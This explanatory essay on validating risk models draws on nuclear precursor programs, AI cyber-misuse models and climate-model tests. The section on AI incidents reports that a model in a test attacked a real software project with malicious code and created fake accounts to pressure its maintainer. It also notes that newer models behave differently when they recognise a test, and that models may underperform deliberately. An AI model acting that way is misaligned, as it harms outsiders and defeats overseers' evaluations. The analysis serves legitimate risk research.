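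All these comparisons pool different reactors. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) describes how analysts calculate core damage frequency for a single reactor from the failure histories of its components and a simulation. That reactor has usually never had a core damage accident, so its own record can't confirm the result. The pooled record does suggest that the estimates have been too low, but the number of accidents in it depends on what people count as an accident. An AI developer who wants to test a risk model against incidents should therefore define an incident before counting any.

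### Counting accidents that almost happened

Core damage is too rare to show whether reactors are becoming safer from one decade to the next, but precursors are more common. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen the event reports that plants must file. When an event such as a loss of outside power has set off a possible accident sequence, they calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage, given whatever else was broken at the time. For faulty equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally qualifies as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. It is classed as "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

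Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Screening left 24 for analysis, and nine of them were precursors. A tenth came from an inspection of a fault that the plant had not reported. In one precursor, at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, a failed gasket let oil leak from a diesel generator. In another, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically, with about a 4 in a million chance of core damage.

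Adding up these chances gives a rough estimate of how often accidents should happen:

accident rate ≈ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / T

where c is the chance that each precursor would have led to core damage and T is the number of reactor-years. Ten precursors at one in 1,000 each are equivalent to a hundredth of an accident. An analyst can calculate this without waiting for an accident, which is why the method is attractive for AI.

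Only the early part of each sequence comes from experience, and the rest comes from the NRC's own plant models. If those models leave out a shared cause like the bad fuel, every c that depends on the generators is too low, and so is the sum. Precursor analysis tests how often sequences start and replaces some assumptions with data, but it still depends on the model.

Rare events also still dominate the total risk. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began, but the two important ones account for about 65 percent of the combined risk. If the true rate had been four important precursors per decade, the chance of seeing two or fewer would still have been about 24 percent. Hunter finds no significant upward trend in precursors and takes this as a sign that the plants manage risk effectively. That may be right, but the record could easily miss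 a doubling in the rate of important precursors.

### Steps that succeed together

The tsunami at Fukushima flooded backup generators at several reactors at once. A risk model that overlooks a shared cause like this, or an attack, can be further off than one that misjudges any single component.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and tests show that each succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. Now suppose that half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 50 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 30 percent, so tests of single steps give exactly the same results as before. But the chance of completing the chain is

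½ × 0.5⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 1.6%

which is more than six times as high. Almost all of the successes come from the skilled attackers.

An analyst can correct for this by estimating the chance of each step among the attackers who have got that far. Most people who complete the first step are skilled, so the chance of completing the next one is higher. The five probabilities become 30, 43, 48, 50 and 50 percent, and multiplying them gives the right answer. If the wording of the question leads experts to consider only success at the previous step, they should answer 43 percent each time after the first, and the product is 1.1 percent.

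Researchers can also test for dependence directly by having people attempt several steps in a row. If 300 attackers from this mixed group tried the full chain, the chance of three or more successes would be about 85 percent, compared with 4 percent if the steps were independent. Researchers can't run a real catastrophe 300 times, but they can run long parts of a cyberattack on a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests.

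Estimating every dependence quickly becomes impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45. Adding a common cause to the model, such as attacker skill, is usually simpler than estimating each pair, but the analyst has to know what that cause is.

Paths that nobody listed are a harder problem. Suppose the paths in a model have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and the missing ones have a 2 percent chance. Every part of the model could pass its tests, and the total would still be only about a third of the true risk. Modelers can add a "leak" term, a probability that the harm happens through causes outside the model, but they rarely have the data to estimate it.

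Precursors help here because plants must report certain faults even if no one included them in a tree. Hunter observes that the recent record has revealed no new ways for components to fail. This is some evidence that the trees for American reactors are fairly complete, at least for the kinds of trouble that a decade of operation produces, which probably don't include a once-in-a-thousand-years tsunami.

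### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI published an attempt to apply these methods to AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack:

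damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first of the six steps is to choose scenarios. Combining SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios. The team kept those that were plausible, that AI seemed likely to affect and, usually, that had been common in the past. There is more data on common attacks, but choosing them leaves out attacks that only AI makes possible.

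The second step breaks each attack into parts. The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. An attack succeeds only if the attacker achieves every goal in the model. The team acknowledged that the trees did not include every path, but for simplicity they set the leak term, which would account for the missing paths, to zero.

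The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. SaferAI used police, government and industry data, mostly from the previous two or three years. The data are poor because attackers say little about their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, the team changed three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. He thought the attacker's chance of collecting the victim's files, which the team had cut from 90 to 25 percent, was much too low. His other objections were milder. The team had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 85 percent, which he called "probably a little high," suggesting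 60 percent instead.

This is a good idea, and other risk modelers could easily copy it. But the test involved one reviewer, who knew he was looking for errors. A reviewer who called every estimate a little high would have caught two of the three errors, so a better test would also count objections to unchanged estimates. No test of this kind can find a mistake that the reviewer and the modelers share.

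In the fourth step, the team chose two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that measure what an AI system can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attacker. Yet the models' largest estimated increase in risk from 2025 AI systems is for amateur phishing, which depends on social engineering. That estimate relies on a guess about how skill at hacking puzzles relates to skill at deception.

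The fifth step turns benchmark results into uplift. For each of a range of tasks, experts imagined an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They then estimated quantities such as the number of attackers and the success rate of each attack step. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates, discuss them and revise them. The study covered only one risk model, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because even that required 50 estimates from each expert in each round.

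The nine experts differed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert estimated a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts far from the group's average ought to be less certain, but only some were. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

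For the other eight risk models, the team used language models to simulate cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. Such gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70 percent lower, the total would be lower by a factor of 37. In the full calculation, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts', and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

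The last step is a simulation that picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Drawing all the values in a round from one expert preserves some of the dependence between them, since an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

In two of the nine models, AI at 2025 levels appeared to *reduce* the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead attackers or get in their way. The other was an artifact. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the simulation calculates the mean from a low value a, a best guess m and a high value b:

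mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range from 1 to 100, its mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert also gives a best guess of 10, but with a range from 5 to 20, the mean falls to 10.8. The risk seems to halve although the best guess hasn't changed. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so some of the apparent reductions in risk come from this difference rather than from AI.

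SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage and suggests using the models to compare risks and set priorities. That is sensible, but the artifact could distort comparisons too, because it affects some models and factors more than others. The estimates for 2025 systems are also out of date now that AI is much better at hacking.

### Checking a step with an uplift trial

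Researchers can test some of these estimates by experiment. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare how many complete a task. Jackson and colleagues count such trials as partial validation and give the example of novice hackers attempting a challenge with unrestricted access to a model.

Suppose a risk model predicts that AI raises novices' chance of completing some step from 10 to 20 percent. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 50 in each group, the chance is only about 29 percent. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence against the prediction, and developers shouldn't treat it as proof that a system is safe.

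It is best to write down predictions before testing them. Murray and colleagues plan to register in advance the effects they expect in cyber trials, because otherwise the experts could adjust their estimates to fit the results. If trials repeatedly contradicted the benchmark-based estimates, that would be a reason to distrust the estimates for steps nobody has tested.

The same approach could apply to biology. Murray and colleagues describe work by the researcher Luca Righetti, who supposes that AI raises the share of science undergraduates who can synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He then estimates how much this would raise the chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. A trial with safe materials could test something close to the supposed effect on undergraduates, but not how many people would want to start an epidemic or how many of those would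 persist through months of failure.

Research groups also cannot recruit some attackers, such as a state's best hackers, for a trial on espionage targets. And a trial measures only the AI systems that exist when it takes place, while risk models are often supposed to estimate the danger from future ones. This is the main reason SaferAI uses benchmarks, which allow the experts to consider systems more capable than any yet built. However, every estimate then depends on judgment about what a benchmark score means outside the test.

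Crime statistics can also be used to test a model. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which criminals both encrypt a victim's files and threaten to publish them. The team expects the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice, so its absence would count against the model. However, Murray and colleagues report that the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for double extortion, now increasingly steals data without encrypting it. If other groups do the same, double extortion could fall even as AI makes ransomware groups more effective. The prediction would be easier to test if it covered all ransomware attacks and specified the AI systems that criminals could actually use.

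### Stable results can still be wrong

When trials are impossible, modelers can at least examine how a model behaves. In sensitivity analysis, they vary one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If a large change in an input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters little. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the ranking of the most important variables stays the same when different experts supply the estimates.

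These checks help people decide where to collect more data, but they can only vary what is already in the model. In the five-step attack, changing one step's probability from 20 to 40 percent raises the result from 0.16 to 0.32 percent. An analyst might report that range with some confidence, although the true figure is 1.6 percent. Varying the inputs doesn't test the assumption that the steps are independent, and it won't reveal a leak term wrongly set to zero.

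A ranking can also be stable because everyone makes the same mistake. SaferAI found that its simulated experts' estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when it described an AI system's ability by its BountyBench score instead of its Cybench score. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but their estimates about crime could still be wrong.

All nine models could be wrong in the same way because they assume that benchmark scores are accurate. Testers may fail to elicit everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform. Either problem would make all the estimates too low while leaving the rankings much the same. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would dominate every other parameter if modelers included it. It should therefore be among the first things a validator asks about.

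### AI incidents as precursors

AI incidents can provide evidence about steps in a risk model that researchers would otherwise have to guess at. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says no harm resulted. Anthropic's assessment, published the same month, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

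The incident shows that an AI system can go beyond a test to attack a real project, and that it can use false identities to pressure a person while doing so. Anyone modeling how AI systems might cause harm on their own can no longer set the probability of those steps to zero. The incident doesn't show that an AI system could turn such an attack into a catastrophe, which would require many further steps. It also doesn't show that the system could have got past its usual safeguards, because the testers had switched off the ones against cyberattacks and given it access to the internet.

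The incident provides much less evidence about frequency. To estimate a rate, an analyst needs to know how many comparable tests took place without an incident. One incident in ten tests would have very different implications from one in 10,000. Even with that number, the 95 percent interval for a rate based on a single event runs from about a fortieth of the observed value to five and a half times it. The rate would also apply to tests with safeguards off, which differ from ordinary use.

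Investigators can, however, rerun an AI incident, which isn't possible with a reactor accident. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it took the target to be part of the test. Investigators can therefore use replays to estimate how likely a system is to attack once it is in such a situation. A precursor estimate also requires knowing how often the situation arises in ordinary use, which replays can't show.

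Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If they attacked less because they recognized the test, the lower rate may not hold outside tests.

A precursor program for AI would need many more such cases, including minor ones. Jackson and colleagues report that incident databases often lack detail about which AI capabilities were involved, and that the main trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. But many of the precursors the NRC identifies are minor faults, such as failed gaskets and faulty fans. An AI equivalent would have to collect similarly minor failures and count how often the same systems worked correctly.

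## Testing a model on conditions it was not built from

Component tests and precursors show how a system behaves under conditions that have already occurred. A risk model for advanced AI must also cover future conditions, since the AI systems, attackers and defenses of two years from now will differ from those in today's data. An out-of-sample test, which uses data or conditions that the builders left out, can at least show how well a model has performed so far under conditions that were new to it.

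Climate scientists have long experience with such tests. They have only one Earth, and it is warming beyond the range measured with instruments. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with hurricane forecasting, where modelers can compare many forecasts with many storms and keep the choices that work. Modelers cannot make these comparisons for the climate of 2100.

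### Fifty years of warming projections

One option is to wait and compare a model's projections with what happens. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) collected 18 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They compared each with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They left the 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years was too short to tell warming from natural variation.

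Of the remaining 17 projections, 10 were consistent with the observed rate of warming, meaning that the 95 percent interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

But this comparison mixes two kinds of error. A climate model calculates how temperature responds to forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. The modelers must separately assume how forcing will grow, which depends on economies and policies. To test the response alone, Hausfather and colleagues calculated an implied transient climate response for each projection and for the real Earth:

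implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The transient climate response is the warming reached when a gradual rise has doubled the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds about 3.7 watts of forcing per square meter. A model might project 0.6°C of warming from an extra 1.2 watts, when forcing actually rises by only 0.8 watts and the Earth warms by 0.4°C. The projection would be 50 percent too warm. But scaled to 3.7 watts, the projected and observed warming both give a response of 1.85°C, so the model would be right about how the climate reacts to forcing.

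By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed the first comparison passed this one, and one that had passed failed. One of the five came from climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 model. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, but it also assumed forcing that grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing. Correcting for that reduces the overestimate to roughly 21 percent, which is within the uncertainty.

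J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which went from passing to failing, had predicted the temperature rise very well. It overestimated the climate's sensitivity and underestimated the forcing, and the errors canceled, which is the danger that Oreskes and colleagues described in groundwater models. Similar but smaller errors offset each other in several other projections from the 1970s. These projections ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made the response too strong, and left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

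Fourteen passes out of 17 are weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent. Three of the projections are scenarios from Hansen's one model, and all 17 were tested against overlapping parts of the same warming. Some of the tests also had little power. Hausfather and colleagues give each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. For example, the interval for the 2001 projection's score on implied response runs from −0.13 to 0.98. The success of the 1970s projections is more impressive, because people at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades.

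### McKitrick's objection

The economist Ross McKitrick argued that Hausfather and colleagues had used the wrong statistical method. In their data, temperature fluctuates around a steady trend, while forcing drifts without returning to one. Regressing one on the other can make the result look more precise than it is. McKitrick instead related year-to-year changes in temperature to those in forcing. The models' responses still didn't differ significantly from the observed one, but the intervals for the observed response were so wide that they extended below zero. He concluded that the records were too short to test the models.

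He also adjusted the observations for El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, and for the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which temporarily cooled the planet. This lowered the observed trend since 1988 from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade. Hansen's two higher scenarios significantly overshot the adjusted trend, before any correction for forcing.

McKitrick is right that a pass means little when the record is short, and most of the projections he reanalyzed had fewer than 30 years of data. His alternative, using yearly changes, has a serious drawback, which he acknowledges. It discards much of the information about slow warming, which is what the models predict. Hausfather and colleagues also had a physical reason for their method. When forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays at about the same temperature, warming should be roughly proportional to forcing. A statistical test on 30 noisy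 years is weak evidence against that relationship.

McKitrick reports that Hausfather promised to correct errors in the paper's mathematical write-up, though McKitrick didn't expect them to affect any important result. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the paper, had already conceded in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction for forcing works poorly when forcing doesn't grow steadily, as in Hansen's lowest scenario. The real forcing is also not known exactly, mainly because the cooling effect of aerosols, tiny particles in the air, is uncertain.

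### Past climates and pretend Earths

Climates of the distant past are a harder test of a climate model than recent decades, which modelers have often adjusted their models to fit. They also provide a result without a 30-year wait, which matters to someone who has to use the model now. At the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, less than half of today's level, and the world was 5 to 7°C colder. A model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide simulates an ice age that is too cold. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this test helped scientists trace the high sensitivity of CESM2, a leading American model, to flaws in how it represents clouds.

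The models do less well on the Sahara of 6,000 years ago. Successive generations have underestimated how much wetter it was than it is now. Past climates are also an imperfect test of how well models predict the future, because scientists must infer past temperatures from evidence such as pollen and sediments, and an ice age can't show how clouds behave in a world warmer than today's.

In a perfect-model test, one climate model stands in for the real Earth. Researchers give a second model or method only the first model's past, use it to predict the first model's future, and check the prediction against what the first model simulated. ClimateBench uses this test for AI systems that learn the climate from data. It provides three stand-in Earths, which would eventually warm by about 2.3, 3.6 and 5.2°C if carbon dioxide doubled. A system is much less likely to predict all three by luck than to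 predict just one.

Watson-Parris and colleagues also used a simulated Earth to test how much ten years of new data can reduce the uncertainty of a projection. They fitted a simple climate model to its temperatures. With data up to 2014, the projected warming by 2050 was still uncertain by almost 1°C, because a sensitive climate with strong cooling from aerosols produces the same past temperatures as a less sensitive climate with weak cooling. Adding data from 2015 to 2025 cut the variance of the projection by about half, which reduces its standard deviation by about 30 percent.

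Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained AI systems to imitate the ocean in the climate model CESM2 under stable preindustrial conditions, then gave them the sunlight, winds and heat from CESM2's simulation of 6,000 years ago. They reproduced the broad pattern of change near the surface but underestimated its size, and missed slow changes in the deep ocean. Further training that improved the fit to the preindustrial climate did not reliably improve the response to the conditions of 6,000 years ago. The test was fairly mild, since at most 0.01 percent of the values in any region lay outside the range of the training climate.

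AI risk analysts could run perfect-model tests with few resources. They could simulate attackers and defenders with a risk they had set themselves, generate four years of incidents, and check whether their method can use those incidents to recover the risk in year ten. A method that fails in a simulation designed to suit it is unlikely to work in the real world. Passing would be weaker evidence about the method, because the analysts would have built their own assumptions into the simulation.

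### Relationships that break in the next generation

Climate scientists can also look for a relationship between a quantity they can measure today and a future change they want to predict. Suppose that, across 30 climate models, those with a higher value of a measurable quantity X also show a larger future change Y. Scientists fit a line to the models' values of X and Y, measure X on the real Earth, and use the line to estimate the likely value of Y. They call this an emergent constraint because the relationship emerges only when they compare many models.

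The best example is melting snow, which exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. Climate models differ almost threefold in the strength of this effect under climate change. But the same effect occurs every spring, when satellites can measure it. Models with a strong spring effect also have a strong long-term one, and Williamson and colleagues show that this relationship has held in three successive generations of models.

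Scientists have had less success with equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Official assessments had put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C since 1979, and many researchers proposed emergent constraints to narrow the range. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) tested whether 11 of these constraints still worked in CMIP6, the generation of models after CMIP5. Ten of the constraints came from CMIP5 models and one from the generation before CMIP5.

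Nearly all the constraints on climate sensitivity became weaker when tested on a newer generation of climate models. Their ranges were 51 percent wider on average, and their best estimates were 12 percent higher. Caldwell and colleagues had earlier reviewed 19 such constraints and found only four credible. They also tested five on a newer generation of models than the one the constraints came from, and only one passed.

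Some of the original relationships may have been coincidences. A climate model produces thousands of quantities, and an analyst who tested 1,000 unrelated ones at the usual 5 percent significance level would find about 50 apparent relationships. Others probably failed because the models had changed. Most of the constraints depend on clouds, and many modeling groups had changed how their models represent clouds for CMIP6. A constraint based on one cloud process works only as long as that process explains most of the differences between models. The snow constraint is safer because X and Y are the same process on different time scales.

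However, a physical explanation isn't a perfect guide to which constraints survive. One constraint that still worked in CMIP6 compares cloud cover in the tropics with cloud cover further south, although Caldwell and colleagues had found no plausible mechanism for it. It may reflect something real that nobody has understood, or code shared by the generations of models.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

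Modeling groups borrow one another's code and often submit several versions of the same model. Of the 42 CMIP6 models that Schlund and colleagues used, four are versions of CESM2. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, averaging the models reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 42 models have a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.3, the models are equivalent to about three independent ones. Adding more models would never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. For projections of the future, the correlation is unknown because the errors have not been observed yet.

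Copies can also make a coincidence look significant. A correlation of 0.35 between X and Y across 20 independent models has a p-value of about 0.13, which most scientists would ignore. If every model appears twice under different names, the correlation stays the same but the apparent p-value drops to about 0.03.

Even models with no common code may make the same mistake. Watson-Parris and colleagues found that between 2015 and 2024, the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space grew about twice as fast as in every CMIP6 model they tested. This could be partly because the simulations left out recent changes in forcing, but even then, the models agreed because they had the same inputs.

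In AI risk analysis, it is harder to see why models agree. Ten risk models that all assume independent attack steps will agree on a figure that is too low. Forecasts from several language models are also far from independent, since developers train the models on much of the same text. A validator should therefore check which inputs and assumptions could have differed between the models. If they all use the same baseline data and list of attack paths, their agreement is no evidence that either is correct.

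### Ten years of held-out data

Every CMIP6 model's historical simulation ends in 2014, and modelers developed these models using observations from before then. Observations from 2015 onward therefore provide a nearly independent test. Almost a third of all warming to date has occurred in that period. ClimateBench v2.0 reserves all observations from these years for testing. Anyone who submits an AI-based climate model must declare its training data and confirm that it includes none of the reserved observations.

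Some CMIP6 models already looked too warm. Their climate sensitivities range from 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP5. ClimateBench scores each model by

S = 1 − (model's error / median CMIP6 model's error)

so a perfect model scores 1 and the median model scores 0. For global temperature, the scores run from −2.6 to 0.7. The lowest score means an error 3.6 times the median, which is worse than the result of predicting no warming at all. Watson-Parris and colleagues name three models that warmed too fast: CanESM5, UKESM1-0-LL and KACE-1-0-G. The last two, from Britain and South Korea, use the same model of the atmosphere, so they are closer to one failure than two.

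The temperature comparison stops in 2022, so it leaves out the record heat of 2023 and 2024 and may make the warmest models look somewhat worse than they are. The simulations also omit a 2020 rule that cut sulfur pollution from ships and a 2022 eruption that put water vapor into the stratosphere, so some apparent model errors may be errors in forcing. Watson-Parris and colleagues use the overall warming since 2015 only to flag models that are inconsistent with what happened, not to rank them, because a better model can do worse on one number by chance. They plan to keep testing the hypothesis that models with good scores on this decade will also make good projections for 2050.

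### How one country changed a forecast

Climate models contain many relationships fitted to limited data, but laws such as the conservation of energy restrict their output. Models of the economic damage from climate change have much less theory to restrict them. Many are regressions that relate past growth to past weather and extend the relationship to temperatures that no modern economy has experienced.

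Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published such a model in *Nature* in April 2024. They estimated that climate change would reduce global income by 19 percent within 26 years, at a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. The loss would reach 62 percent by 2100. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that critics found this about three times as large as similar earlier estimates.

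The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, used the model to estimate damage in its long-term climate scenarios. Banks and regulators use these scenarios to study financial risk, so a mistake in a regression could affect judgments about banks worldwide.

American researchers Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found such a mistake by removing one country at a time from the data. Removing most countries barely changed the results, but removing Uzbekistan changed them sharply, according to the Daily Herald. The estimated loss fell from 62 to 23 percent by 2100 and from 19 to 6 percent by 2050, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*. The data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90 percent in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90 percent in 2010.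 World Bank figures cited by the news agency Fergana show no such swings.

A small country can have this effect because extreme values strongly influence a regression. Suppose that in a hot year growth falls by 0.1 percentage points in 99 countries, and a data error makes it appear to fall by 90 points in one more. The average recorded fall is then about 1 point, ten times the fall in a typical country.

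Schötz (2025) made a separate critique in *Matters Arising*, arguing that Kotz and colleagues had understated their uncertainty by ignoring similarities between neighboring regions. Such regions often have similar weather and economic fortunes, so 100 regions may provide much less information than 100 independent cases. Treating them as independent is the same mistake as counting copies of a climate model as separate models. Schötz found that the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction.

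Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, changed their method, and estimated a loss of 17 percent instead of 19, with a wider range. *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions that belong to the same economic zone. The authors replied that correlations weaken with distance.

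The revised figure of 17 percent isn't very reassuring. Removing the faulty data from the original model gave 6 percent, so getting back to 17 percent depended partly on changes to the method. If reasonable choices of method can change the answer that much, they are a major source of uncertainty.

NGFS (2025) warned users about the critiques in August. It later told them to take the retraction into account when using the affected scenarios and promised a new method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026.

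AI risk modelers can copy the test that exposed the error by removing one expert, one incident or one benchmark at a time and recalculating. SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, used nine human experts, so removing each expert in turn would take only nine extra runs. If the estimate falls by two-thirds without one of them, users should know that before they rely on it. The test would miss errors shared across sources, such as a mistake that all nine experts made.

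### Holding out later AI systems

Trends in AI capability are easier to test than estimates of harm, because new systems arrive every few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found that the time horizon on mostly software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also noted that the doubling time had recently been closer to four months.

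An analyst can treat every system released after their paper as held-out data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon t months later should be

horizon = 1 hour × 2^(t/d)

The table compares this with METR's first estimates for three later systems.

| System | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
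|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours (1 to 4.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 20) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 14.5 hours (6 to 98) |

The long-run, seven-month trend was consistent with the first two systems but underpredicted the third. The four-month trend's predictions fell within METR's interval for all three, though the last was half of METR's best estimate. Someone planning around the seven-month trend would have expected about a fifth of the measured capability after one year.

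The test is less decisive than the table may suggest. METR warned that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was extremely noisy because the system had nearly exhausted the set of tasks. With a starting value of one hour, the estimate's interval of 6 to 98 hours fits any doubling time between about 1.7 and 4.4 months, and the starting value is uncertain too. More capable systems have come out since, and a test with too few long tasks can't measure them well, so a capability trend can become untestable just when capabilities are growing fastest.

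An analyst with two trends to choose from can wait for the results and pick whichever fits. A forecast counts as a prediction only if the analyst chooses one trend, or assigns a probability to each, before the new systems arrive. Holding out old data is a weaker substitute, because an analyst who already knows what happened in 2026 isn't really forecasting it from 2025 data.

The correction for forcing suggests a better test. A trend over time combines the growth of inputs, such as computing power, with the response of capability to those inputs. Suppose a forecaster expects developers to quadruple their computing power in a year and the time horizon to quadruple as a result. If computing power instead grows 16-fold and the horizon does too, the forecast horizon is a quarter of the actual one, but the assumed response was right. An analyst who recorded both assumptions could tell which one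 failed. This is harder than in climate science, because anyone can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, while developers often don't disclose how much computing power they use or how they have improved their methods.

### From capability to harm

Risk modelers can't predict how much damage AI will do from a forecast of time horizons alone, even a perfect one. They also need to know how benchmark scores relate to harm. That relationship resembles an emergent constraint in that it may hold for one generation of AI systems and fail in the next, once developers change their training methods or attackers start using the systems differently. Uplift trials on newer systems could help show whether the relationships that SaferAI's experts estimated in 2025 still hold.

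Climate scientists can test a model against physics when they have no outcomes to check. ClimateBench requires every model to pass a set of physical tests before it can receive a score. For example, a model's energy budget must balance, and land must warm faster than ocean when greenhouse gases increase. Watson-Parris and colleagues describe consistency with physical laws as a substitute for testing the forecast itself.

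Modelers could apply similar entry tests to AI risk models, though most would rely on arithmetic and resource limits instead of physics. Suppose a model assumes that each attacker makes 1,000 attempts a year and that each attempt takes 20 hours of human work. Each attacker would then need 20,000 hours, but a year has only 8,760, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Criminals also can't collect more in ransoms than their victims can pay, and a pathogen can't spread before it has had time to multiply. AI can loosen some of these limits. If AI agents do the work, the attacker's hours matter less, and the modeler needs to check the cost of computing power instead.

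Other rules are useful as warnings. For example, an attacker who can ignore an AI tool usually shouldn't be worse off for having it. Two of SaferAI's nine models break this rule, and a reviewer who checked it could have found the averaging artifact behind part of that result.

Tests like these can rule out some models, but those that pass can still disagree widely. Even in climate science, models built on the same physics give estimates of climate sensitivity that differ by a factor of three, mostly because of clouds. Known laws cover far less of AI risk. They don't determine, for example, how many people want to cause harm, how long they persist or how quickly defenders respond. Modelers can still measure these quantities and check whether they stay stable from one generation of AI systems to the next. Stable quantities are a safer basis for extrapolation, but only to systems and attackers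 similar to those already observed.

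## Running a stress test and checking it

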